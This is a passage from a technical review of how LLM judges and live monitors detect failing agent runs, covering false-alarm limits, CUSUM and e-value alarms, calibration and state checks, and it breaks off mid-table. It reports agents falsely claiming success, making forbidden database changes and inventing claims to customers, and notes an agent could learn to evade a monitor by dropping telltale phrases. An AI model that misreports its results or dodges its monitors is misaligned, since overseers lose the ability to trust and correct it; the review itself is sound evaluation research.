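These error rates are higher than an operator should expect on ordinary runs, because Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues selected runs that three other models often misjudged, and the failed runs are deliberate near misses, not crashes or loops. The researchers also did not measure how often independent annotators agreed, and some of the labels are debatable. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 judged that a run had failed, although the benchmark counts it as a success. It concluded that a copy of a code repository was in the program's default folder instead of the one named in the instruction. If Opus 4.7 was right, a user who cared about the folder might well agree with it.

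### What strict graders mean for the case against lenient ones

Many LLM judges are too lenient, but some of the leading models of 2026 wrongly fail a third or more of good runs in at least one setup. Telling such a judge to be more sceptical could make it fail even more good runs. An operator therefore has to measure both error rates for the particular model, prompt and kind of task, and measure them again after changing any of the three.

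Faulty tests also complicate the evidence that judges miss failures. If a test wrongly fails a good run and a judge passes the run, a study that treats the test as ground truth will count the judge's correct verdict as a missed failure.

The same problem can inflate counts of false success, because when a grader wrongly fails a run, an agent that accurately reported success will seem to have made a false claim. In AgentRewardBench, 130 of the 909 runs that the rules failed (14%) were good. Suppose the same share applied to the 1,730 failed customer-service runs that Advani analysed, and that the agent had claimed success in every wrongly failed run. About 250 of the 616 false successes would then be real successes. This calculation is pessimistic, since a check that compares databases doesn't depend on how an agent words its answer and is probably more reliable than one that matches text.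 Even so, most of the false successes would remain. To find out how many were labelled correctly, people would need to review a sample of the runs in which the test and the agent's report disagree.

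## The case for a fixed false-alarm limit: alarms that need accumulated evidence

The judges and graders described so far mostly give one verdict per run. A monitor that watches an agent at work decides after every step whether to raise an alarm, so it has many chances to be wrong about the same run. Some engineers therefore start by setting a false-alarm limit, which is the share of successful runs they are willing to interrupt, such as 10%. They then look for the alarm rule that catches the most failures within that limit.

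Such a limit is hard to keep with a rule that raises an alarm whenever one step's score crosses a threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 independent steps within 10%, an operator would have to cut the chance at each step to about 0.1%. Only extreme scores would then raise an alarm, and a failing agent may never produce one. The operator can instead keep a running total of the evidence and raise an alarm when it gets high enough. Several mildly bad steps can then outweigh one very bad step.

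### Counting errors in hardware

Hardware engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A processor or memory module can return a wrong result because of a passing disturbance or because it is broken. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) cites measurements in which transient faults outnumbered permanent ones by ratios from 4:1 to 1,000:1. Replacing modules at their first error would therefore waste many sound ones. In civil aviation and telecommunications, technicians commonly replaced modules in which the repair shop then found no permanent fault. On a spacecraft, the same mistake can use up the spares. But a broken module left in place can bring down the whole system.

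One well-known answer is the alpha-count. *Threshold-Based Mechanisms to Discriminate Transient from Intermittent Faults* (Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, 2000) analyses it mathematically. (An intermittent fault comes and goes, but its cause lies in the component itself.) In its basic form, the alpha-count keeps a score for each component. An error adds 1 to the score, and a correct result multiplies it by a constant K between 0 and 1. When the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the component as faulty.

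For example, suppose K is 0.8 and the threshold is 2.5. A single error raises the score to 1, and the score then fades. Three errors in a row raise it to 3 and trigger the rule. If every second result is wrong, the rule triggers at the fourth error, but if only every tenth result is wrong, the score never rises above 1.2. With a higher K, each error affects the score for longer.

In *A Tunable Add-On Diagnostic Protocol for Time-Triggered Systems*, Serafini, Suri and colleagues built on this idea for the networks of computers that control cars and aircraft. Their protocol keeps penalty and reward counters for each computer and gathers more evidence before disconnecting a faulty one. Designers can adjust how readily it disconnects a computer, depending on how critical that computer's functions are.

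Pizza and colleagues preferred to calculate the probability of a permanent fault after every test, using Bayes' rule. With a probability, the engineer can also consider what is at stake, such as how many spares remain, whereas a counting rule goes straight from evidence to action. In their calculation, the probability never reaches zero, however many tests the module passes, because the module may have broken very recently or have a fault that the tests can't detect. However, the method requires knowing how often each kind of fault occurs and how often the tests detect it. Operators seldom have such figures for a new agent, so the thresholds for the agent monitors below are based on past runs instead.

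### How accumulation filters a spike

The alpha-count needs a clear-cut error or success at each step, but many agent monitors produce a score. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, can accumulate scores of any size:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − k), starting from W_0 = 0

S_t is the risk score at step t, k is an allowance subtracted at every step, and W_t is the running total. The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold. The table shows two runs with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 3.

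| Step | Run A: score | Run A: total | Run B: score | Run B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.5 (alarm) |

Run A has the highest single score, but its total falls back without setting off the alarm. Run B never scores above 1.2, yet its total sets off the alarm at the fifth step. No threshold on single scores could flag run B without also flagging run A.

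The allowance determines how bad a steady score has to be to set off the alarm. If every step scores 0.5 or less, the total stays at zero however long the run lasts. The floor at zero prevents a good start from delaying the alarm for a later failure. Without it, 20 steps with a score of 0 would take the total to −10, and an agent that then began to score 1.2 would set off the alarm after 19 steps instead of five.

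Accumulation doesn't filter out every spike, since a single score of 3.5 would raise an alarm at once. It also doesn't keep false alarms below any particular limit, because ordinary fluctuations can add up too, and the longer the run, the more likely they are to reach the threshold. The operator still needs a way to choose the threshold.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) treats the alarm as a statistical test. The method works with any verifier, a model that scores the run after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, and the alternative is that it will fail. Raising an alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis, so a false alarm means rejecting it when it is true.

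E-valuator measures the evidence with a density ratio:

M_t = p_fail(S_1, …, S_t) / p_success(S_1, …, S_t)

The numerator is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the scores so far in a run that will fail, and the denominator is their probability in a run that will succeed. When M_t is 10, the scores are ten times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

Suppose a verifier rates each step good or bad, independently of the others, and rates 60% of steps bad in failing runs and 20% in successful ones. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each bad rating multiplies it by 60/20, or 3, and each good rating by 40/80, or 0.5. One bad rating followed by two good ones takes the ratio to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. Three bad ratings in a row take it to 27.

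Under Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the ratio M_t ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 10 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, however many steps the run has. This works because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a successful run, the average multiplier at each step is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $10 can't have more than $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $10 is at most one in ten. In failing runs, the logarithm of the density ratio grows faster on average than that of any other measure of evidence with this fair-game property.

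In practice, nobody knows the two densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from past runs. For each step number, they train a logistic regression to estimate g, the probability that the run will succeed given its scores so far. They then calculate

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. The second factor removes the effect of the base rate, leaving only the evidence from the scores.

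An estimated ratio may not behave like a fair game, in which case Ville's threshold no longer guarantees the false-alarm limit. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using a second set of past runs that were not used to estimate the ratio. For each successful run in this set, it records the highest value of M_t. A successful run sets off a false alarm only if its highest value exceeds the threshold, so each run counts once, whether the monitor checked it five or 50 times. If an operator knew the distribution of these highest values, the right threshold for a 10% limit would be the value that exactly 10% of successful runs exceed.

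The threshold needs a safety margin because the calibration sample is limited. With confidence 1 − δ, the calibrated threshold keeps the false-alarm rate on future runs at or below α. The highest threshold the sample can supply is the largest of the maxima from its n successful runs. For a 10% limit, even this threshold is too low if all n maxima fall below the value that 10% of successful runs exceed, which happens with probability 0.9^n. That probability is 5.2% with 28 runs and 4.7% with 29, so an operator who wants 95% confidence needs at least 29 successful calibration runs. With fewer, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

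The general rule is n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). At the same confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 successful runs and a 1% limit requires 299.

With the minimum of 29 successful runs, the alarm may still miss many failures, because the threshold is the highest value that any of those runs reached and a failing run has to exceed it. With 100 successful runs, the threshold can drop to the fifth-highest value, so the alarm flags 4% of the known good runs. The limit has to be that strict for the operator to be confident of flagging fewer than 10% of new good runs. With 1,000 runs, the alarm can flag about 8% of the known good runs and still meet that requirement, so it can catch more failures.

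### How well E-valuator worked

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of maths problems and factual questions, and its false-alarm rate stayed below every limit they tried. The table shows results for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources, with the limit set at 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
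| Density ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The first method flagged a run whenever the verifier gave it less than a 40% chance of success, and its false-alarm rate far exceeded the limit. The second slightly exceeded the limit, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The third stayed well within the limit but caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. This comparison somewhat favors E-valuator, which also raised more than twice as many false alarms as the third method and so used more of what the limit allowed. A 40% false-alarm limit is also much looser than most operators would accept.

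Correcting the verifier's raw scores so that they are accurate probabilities is enough to choose the threshold that minimises total harm, but it doesn't keep the false-alarm rate within a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example. A verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 in the large group and 500 in the small group will succeed. An operator who flags every run with less than a 1% chance of success, perhaps hoping for a false-alarm rate below 1%, will flag 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

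### CURA and long desktop tasks

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, August 2026) applied a similar guarantee to longer runs. It monitored an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus that attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, with up to 100 steps per task. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It ended 64 of the failed runs by claiming success and never used the command for reporting failure.

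CURA uses only what the software around the agent already records, without calling a language model. It combines six signals at each step. One counts phrases such as "going in circles" or "different approach" over the last ten steps. Such phrases appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. Another measures how much text the agent produces. Two more measure how unusual the step is compared with successful runs, one by features such as its duration and length, and the other by what appears on the screen. The last two track whether the agent is reaching new screens or returning to old ones.

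CURA puts the signals on a common scale, adds them to give S_t, and feeds the sum into a CUSUM with k = 0.5. To set the threshold, Kumar and colleagues used successful runs that they had held back while fitting the signals. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages, testing each time whether the data ruled out a false-alarm rate above the limit. They kept the last threshold that passed. This procedure gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the limit, and it requires no failed runs.

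| Limit | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median steps before the end | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 74% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 61% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 48% |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures. With the 10% limit, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures and wrongly flagged 19 of the 290 successful runs. About one run in five failed in this test. If one in 20 had failed, only 25% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate stays within the limit.

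To check the guarantee on new runs, Kumar and colleagues randomly split the successful runs into fitting, calibration and test groups 200 times. With a 10% limit, the false-alarm rate in the test group exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% that the guarantee permits. CURA's average recall fell only slightly, to 41%. Its alarms also came early enough to act on. When the agent retried 70 tasks it had failed, with help from a stronger model after an alarm, it completed 23 of them.

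### Is it just counting steps?

Failed runs in this test were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so CURA may have been detecting little more than length. On finished runs, a version of CURA with eight signals had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for the number of tokens the agent produced. With only 71 failures, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

A run's total length isn't known until it ends, so Kumar and colleagues also compared their method with two other live alarms. One was a CUSUM that used only the number of tokens at each step. The other flagged every run that passed a certain number of steps. They calibrated all three methods the same way.

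| Limit | CURA | Tokens only | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The cells show the share of failures caught. CURA's figures come from the random divisions described above, while the other two methods were tested on their own calibration runs, which gave them an advantage. Even allowing for that, CURA led by only about five failures out of 71 at the 10% limit, and the token count did slightly better at the 5% limit. CURA probably helps at looser limits, but a simple step count caught about a third of the failures within the 10% limit, so operators should try one before installing anything more elaborate.

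### Learning which signs to count

Kumar and colleagues chose most of CURA's signals by hand, and E-valuator depends on whatever verifier the operator already has. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a signal specifically for the alarm. The method starts with a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the tool reported a failure" and "the agent repeated an earlier action". It then searches for combinations, joined by AND and OR, that are often true in failing runs and rarely true in successful ones. An engineer can read the resulting rule and see why the alarm went off, which is much harder with a neural network's score.

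A combination that is true at one step is weak evidence, so the method accumulates it by multiplication:

E_t = ∏ exp(λX_s) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)), for s = 1 to t

X_s is 1 if the rule applies at step s and 0 if it doesn't. p₀ is a reference rate for how often the rule applies in successful runs, and λ controls how much each occurrence counts. With p₀ = 0.2 and exp(λ) = 6, the denominator is 2. Each step where the rule applies then multiplies the total by 3, and every other step halves it, as in the example of good and bad ratings. The alarm threshold is again 1/α.

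Chen and colleagues also learn and calibrate the rule on the same runs, which helps when successful runs are scarce. Their computer-checked proofs give limits on both false alarms and missed failures, under two main conditions. Future runs must resemble past ones of the same kind, and replacing a single past run must barely change what the method learns. But if the best available rule applies almost as often in good runs as in bad ones, the limit on missed failures will be too loose to help.

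The test used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on a shorter version of SWE-bench. The monitor wrongly stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate was 18.3% across all runs and 21.6% among those the monitor allowed to finish. These figures imply that it caught about 30% of the failures and that 91% of its alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct 82% of the time, because 82% of all runs failed. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, since the percentages would fit a test with as few as three false alarms among 22 successful runs.

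### How much time accumulation needs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a monitor that learns what a normal run looks like rather than using a list of warning signs. It is built around an echo-state network, a neural network with fixed random connections in which only the final layer learns. The network learns from successful runs to predict the record of the next step in three channels: the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details of the action. A large prediction error suggests the run is no longer normal.

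Each channel has its own CUSUM, and the monitor compares the highest of the three totals with the threshold. Averaging the channels would dilute a problem that shows up in only one of them. As in E-valuator, the threshold comes from the highest value that each successful run reached.

The echo-state monitor's advantage over a detector with no memory of earlier steps was larger when the run continued for longer after the fault. Across the study's 1,002 runs with planted faults, the monitor's recall was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, 14 points higher when four to eight steps remained, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. The two detectors differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if accumulating evidence explained much of the gain.

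Many failures don't leave that much time. The study also tested runs from AFTraj-2K, a collection from other researchers, and 771 of the tested runs were failures. When at least nine steps remained after the fault, the echo-state monitor caught 51% of failures and the memoryless detector caught 17%. But only 7% of the failures had that many steps left, and 61% ended within three steps of the fault. Overall, the echo-state monitor caught 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm limit, about as many as random alarms would catch. Its AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked whole runs fairly well, but its alarms weren't useful at such a strict limit.

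### Two settings of the same alarm

The same monitor can look excellent or useless depending on the false-alarm limit. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from a map of an agent's behaviour. The map, a finite-state automaton, has one state for each kind of action, such as searching or editing, and an arrow wherever one action followed another in past runs. A new run is a path through the map. An agent that keeps moving between the same few states has a high cycle rate, and the monitor raises an alarm when this rate crosses a threshold.

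Cho and colleagues tested the monitor on runs by SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. With a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. They suggest this setting for automatic intervention, where a false alarm could ruin good work. With a lenient threshold, the monitor caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. They consider this setting suitable for alerting a person.

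The lenient setting looks much better than it is, because 84.3% of the test runs had failed. Flagging every run would have caught all the failures, and 84.3% of the alarms would have been correct. The monitor improved on that precision by about two points and missed 15% of failures in return. With b as the share of runs that fail, the false-alarm rate follows from the published figures:

False-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × b/(1 − b)

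| Cycle-rate threshold | Failures caught | Precision in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision if 10% of runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 70% | 12% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At the lenient setting, the monitor flags about 70% of successful runs. If one run in ten failed, seven out of eight alarms would be false, and checking runs at random would work almost as well. Cho and colleagues note that the base rate dominates these results. Their automaton features ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run.

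The perfect precision at the strict setting is fragile too. The test contained only about 63 successful runs, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. If the rate were that high and one run in ten failed, only 18% of the alarms would be correct.

An operator with a 10% false-alarm limit might prefer the threshold of 0.917, which about six of the 63 successful runs exceeded. At that threshold the monitor catches 39% of failures, close to CURA's 42%, although the agents and tasks were different. For a 10% limit with 95% confidence, E-valuator's rule would allow only two successful runs above the threshold, so the certified threshold would be higher and catch fewer failures.

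### Missed failures and changed conditions

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any false-alarm limit, so the guarantee alone is no reason to trust that a run without an alarm is going well. With the 10% limit, CURA missed 58% of failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that an operator can swap the two hypotheses and limit missed failures instead. The operator then has to set the threshold using failed runs, which become scarcer as agents improve, and false alarms no longer have a guaranteed limit.

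The limit is also an average over all successful runs. An operator could meet a 10% limit overall while flagging half of the successful runs on the hardest tasks, if successful runs on easy tasks rarely set off the alarm. This is a particular risk for signals like CURA's, because a difficult task can make even a successful agent take longer, repeat itself and change its plan.

Errors in the calibration labels weaken the method in two ways. If a lenient judge chooses the "successful" runs, some will be failures with high totals, which raise the threshold and cause the monitor to catch fewer failures. If a strict judge chooses them, it may discard good but untidy runs. The threshold will then be too low for the untidy runs that real users accept, and the false-alarm rate can exceed the limit even though the mathematics is correct.

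The guarantee also holds only while conditions stay the same. When Kumar and colleagues switched the agent's planning to Claude Opus 5 without changing CURA's threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. The echo-state monitor did worse. When calibrated on runs by Qwen 2.5, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs by Llama 3.1 on matching tasks and ranked runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Recalibrating it on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the monitor could work on the new model, but only after recalibration.

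Even the meaning of a signal can change between tasks. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in WebArena successful runs contained more loops than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4), perhaps because exploring a website involves going back and forth. A loop alarm designed for the coding agent would flag the wrong runs in WebArena.

An operator should therefore recalibrate after any change of model, tools or type of task. Each recalibration needs at least 29 successful runs, and until the operator has them, there is no guaranteed limit on false alarms. Training the agent can also change the conditions, because the agent could learn to avoid CURA's alarms by leaving out the telltale phrases and finishing early. Kumar and colleagues recommend never training an agent against its monitor.

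### Failures that are quick and quiet

Accumulating evidence works best on agents that struggle for a long time. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in the browser and none in the media player or in document editing. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated little and confidently claimed success, so there was no run of bad steps to add up.

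A failed run can even look identical to a good one. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99. The agent's behaviour was indistinguishable in the two runs, so no threshold on it could have separated them.

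Direct checks of the result can catch some of these failures without accumulating evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested a check that recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the data its tools returned. It caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 successful runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised that to 96%, still with no false alarms. On the same runs, the behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of the 63 successful runs. In a later test on new tasks, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 successful runs. These checks need no calibration runs, but someone has to know in advance what a correct answer must contain, which is much easier for a sum than for the style of a document.

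## Does a judge need better evidence or a different threshold?

An operator whose judge misses too many failures can make it stricter or give it more evidence. Suppose the judge reads only the agent's final reply, and the agent's mistake left that reply unchanged. The judge then receives the same text for the failed run as for a good one, so it flags both equally often at any threshold. A lenient setting might flag 20% of each, and a strict setting 80%. If the judge could also read the database, it might both catch more failures and raise fewer false alarms.

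A different threshold helps when a judge ranks runs well but has its pass/fail cutoff in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to have this problem in Subramanian's test, where it wrongly failed 46% of good runs but had an AUROC of 0.933. An operator therefore needs to know whether a judge's problem is its ranking or its cutoff.

### Faults planted in correct runs

Mohammadi's simulated customer-support desk lets us separate the two problems. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure, which requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and check that the item is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if no refund is due, and its reply may state only what the tool results support. The refund tool issues the money even if the agent never checked eligibility.

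A fixed script follows this procedure perfectly. To create a faulty run, a program changes one step of the script and replays it, so the tools respond to the mistake as they would in a real run. This gives exact labels without human annotators. The test set contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

| Fault | What the agent does | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No |
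| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No |
| Skipped check | Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds an amount that nobody authorised | No |
| Early stop | Stops before acting and sends a holding message | Yes |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes |

### Paired discrimination

Every faulty run has a clean original, the same case without the fault. Paired discrimination compares a judge's verdicts on the two:

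Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A score of +1 means the judge flags every faulty run and none of the originals. A score of 0 means it flags faulty runs and originals at the same rate.

For example, the judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund. If the agent skipped the eligibility check in all 17, the customer would still get the right amount and the same reply, so the judge would read the same 17 texts and flag the same 13. Its recall would be 76%, but so would its false-alarm rate, which makes its paired discrimination 0.

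Mohammadi compared five judges. Three used Qwen 2.5 14B, a medium-sized open model. One used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the last was a program with eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only (14B) | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Checks every step (14B) | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Checks every step, majority of three (14B) | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
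| Checks every step (8B) | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

For the reply-only judge, subtracting the second column from the first gives 28 points, well above its paired score of 16. Two of the faults can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most refunds whether or not anything was wrong. Pairing removes this effect because it compares each faulty run with the same kind of case. (The paired scores cover the 251 faulty runs whose originals were in the test set.)

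The small judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs as faulty. Because three quarters of them were, its F1 score was still 0.85 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best possible score). In 222 of its 297 correct alarms, it also named the exact faulty step. So it had the evidence and could often locate the fault, but its yes-or-no verdict was useless for telling faulty runs from sound ones. More evidence would not fix this, but a larger model or a different prompt might.

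Mohammadi later reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and the judge became more lenient. Its recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and it flagged 23 clean runs instead of 33. Its paired discrimination on those faults stayed at zero, so the update had the same effect as changing the threshold.

### Why a clean record on 100 runs is not enough

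The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, so this result alone doesn't show that it can safely block refunds automatically. The usual 95% interval ends at 3.6% because a judge with that rate has about a 2.5% chance (0.964^100) of flagging none of 100 good runs.

At that rate, just over half of the judge's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty. To be confident that at least nine in ten would be correct, the operator would have to show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.5%, which would take around 735 clean runs with no false alarms.

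### Seeing a fault and checking for it

The reply-only and step-checking judges differed in both instructions and evidence, so Mohammadi tested each factor separately. When a judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination was +0.69 on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Telling it to check each step raised this to +1.00. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply could not tell the faulty runs from their originals. The judge therefore needed the extra evidence, and its instructions affected how much of that evidence it used.

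Even the step-checking judge did badly on unsupported claims, where its paired discrimination was only +0.18. The program had planted four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. It had all the evidence it needed but didn't compare the reply with the steps.

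Planted faults may also differ from the ones agents make on their own. Mohammadi had Qwen 2.5 14B work on 60 cases itself, and the fixed rules and an outcome check flagged 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which is visible in the reply.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (of 13) | Other runs flagged (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 11 | 18 |
| Checks every step | 6 | 4 |

Here the reply-only judge caught almost twice as many failures but also raised many more false alarms. Neither judge was clearly better at telling the two groups apart. The sample is small, the labels miss two of the six fault types, and the same model served as agent and judge. Still, the value of reading every step depends on how often real faults don't show in the reply.

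### Programs that read the final state

An operator can also replace the judge with state checks. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote such checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. Each check reads the program's files, settings or internal data. On a sample of 120 finished runs, they compared the checks and an LLM judge with human verdicts. The judge searched the record for relevant steps, looked at the screenshots, and could ask for more.

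The state checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs (94%), and the judge agreed with it on 95 (79%). In desktop software, a serious mistake can look tiny on the screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which a program that reads the cells will detect. Wei and colleagues do not separate the disagreements into false alarms and missed failures, so the comparison shows only that the state checks made fewer errors in total.

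The checks reached that level of agreement only after repairs. AI agents wrote and tested them, but the versions that passed those tests agreed with people on only 85.2% of the sample, not much more than the judge did. Wei and colleagues then ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each check's result with an LLM's reading of the run. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks, about one task in six, and an automated procedure repaired 68 of these. This process would have missed any errors that the check and the LLM shared.

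Some requirements are also hard to check with code. A program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with at least one such requirement from the benchmark, so the 120-run comparison covers only work suited to state checks. Checks can also reject good work if they accept only one form of it, as some coding tests do.

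### A rule against forbidden changes

State checks normally compare the final state with a known correct answer, which a live service doesn't have. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a much simpler rule on 2,160 customer-service runs from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench. The rule fails a run if the task called for a change to the database and the agent made none, or if the agent made a change when the task called for none. In one run, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The LLM judge passed the run, but the rule failed it because the agent should not have changed the database.

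Two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 55 runs fully correct and 53 in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. In 11 of those 53, the agent made a change when the task called for none. Im ran three judges on the full transcripts, with and without the company's policy document.

| Method | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
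|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule was bound to score perfectly on forbidden changes, because Im counted a run in that group only if the agent had made a change in a task that called for none, which is exactly what the rule tests. The judges' results are still alarming, because the two older models passed almost every run in the group, and cancelling a booking against policy is a serious failure.

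The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten more wrong decisions than the rule did, but it also marked nine more correct runs as failures. Im found no significant difference between the two in overall agreement with the annotators.

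For the rule to work, someone must also specify in advance when a change is right. Im suggests doing this for each type of request, which would take little work. But the same airline may allow one cancellation and forbid another because of the fare or the timing, so an engineer would have to write the policy's conditions into the rule for such requests and maintain them.

### When more information makes a judge stricter

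The policy document is clearly relevant evidence, but it had little effect on the two older models and harmed the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 51 wrong decisions instead of 34, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs instead of 11. Treating these counts as the results of a yes-or-no judge gives an AUROC of 0.72 without the policy and 0.62 with it. The document made the judge fail more runs, much as a stricter threshold would, and also made it worse at separating good runs from bad.

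*PROBE* (2026), a study of how well agents follow company policies, reports the same tendency. Its judge found violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. The judge missed only four violations but raised 121 false alarms, flagging almost three quarters of the compliant cases.

Policy compliance is hard to judge partly because people disagree about policies too, and more evidence can't settle a case if nobody has decided what the policy requires. Im's two annotators gave the same answer on policy compliance for only 74% of runs, even after discussing the criteria. No automatic method agreed with their final labels more often than a rule that called every run compliant.

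Leaving information out can also cause false alarms. In some of Im's runs, a second model had to approve each change before the agent made it. To save space, the software showed this model only the first 800 characters of each message. The checking model rejected a retail agent's legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could find no proof that the order was still pending. The proof was at character 950 of a tool result. Almost 60% of the retail tool results were longer than the cut-off. An operator who sees many false alarms from a judge should therefore check what the software removes before adjusting the threshold.

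### Verifiers that look for their own evidence

A judge could instead choose what to inspect. *VeriCUA* describes a verifier that starts after the agent has finished. It explores the device or program, lists the task's implied requirements, and then chooses checks for each one, such as taking a screenshot, opening a file or querying a database. It can use the agent's report of success to decide where to look, but not as proof. It can confirm a requirement with one lasting piece of evidence, such as a saved file, but needs two separate checks to reject one. It abstains if the evidence leaves too much unsettled.

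Its developers compared it with an LLM judge that receives only the final screenshot and with a program that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives the share of failures missed, then the share of good runs wrongly flagged.

| Test | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | VeriCUA undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
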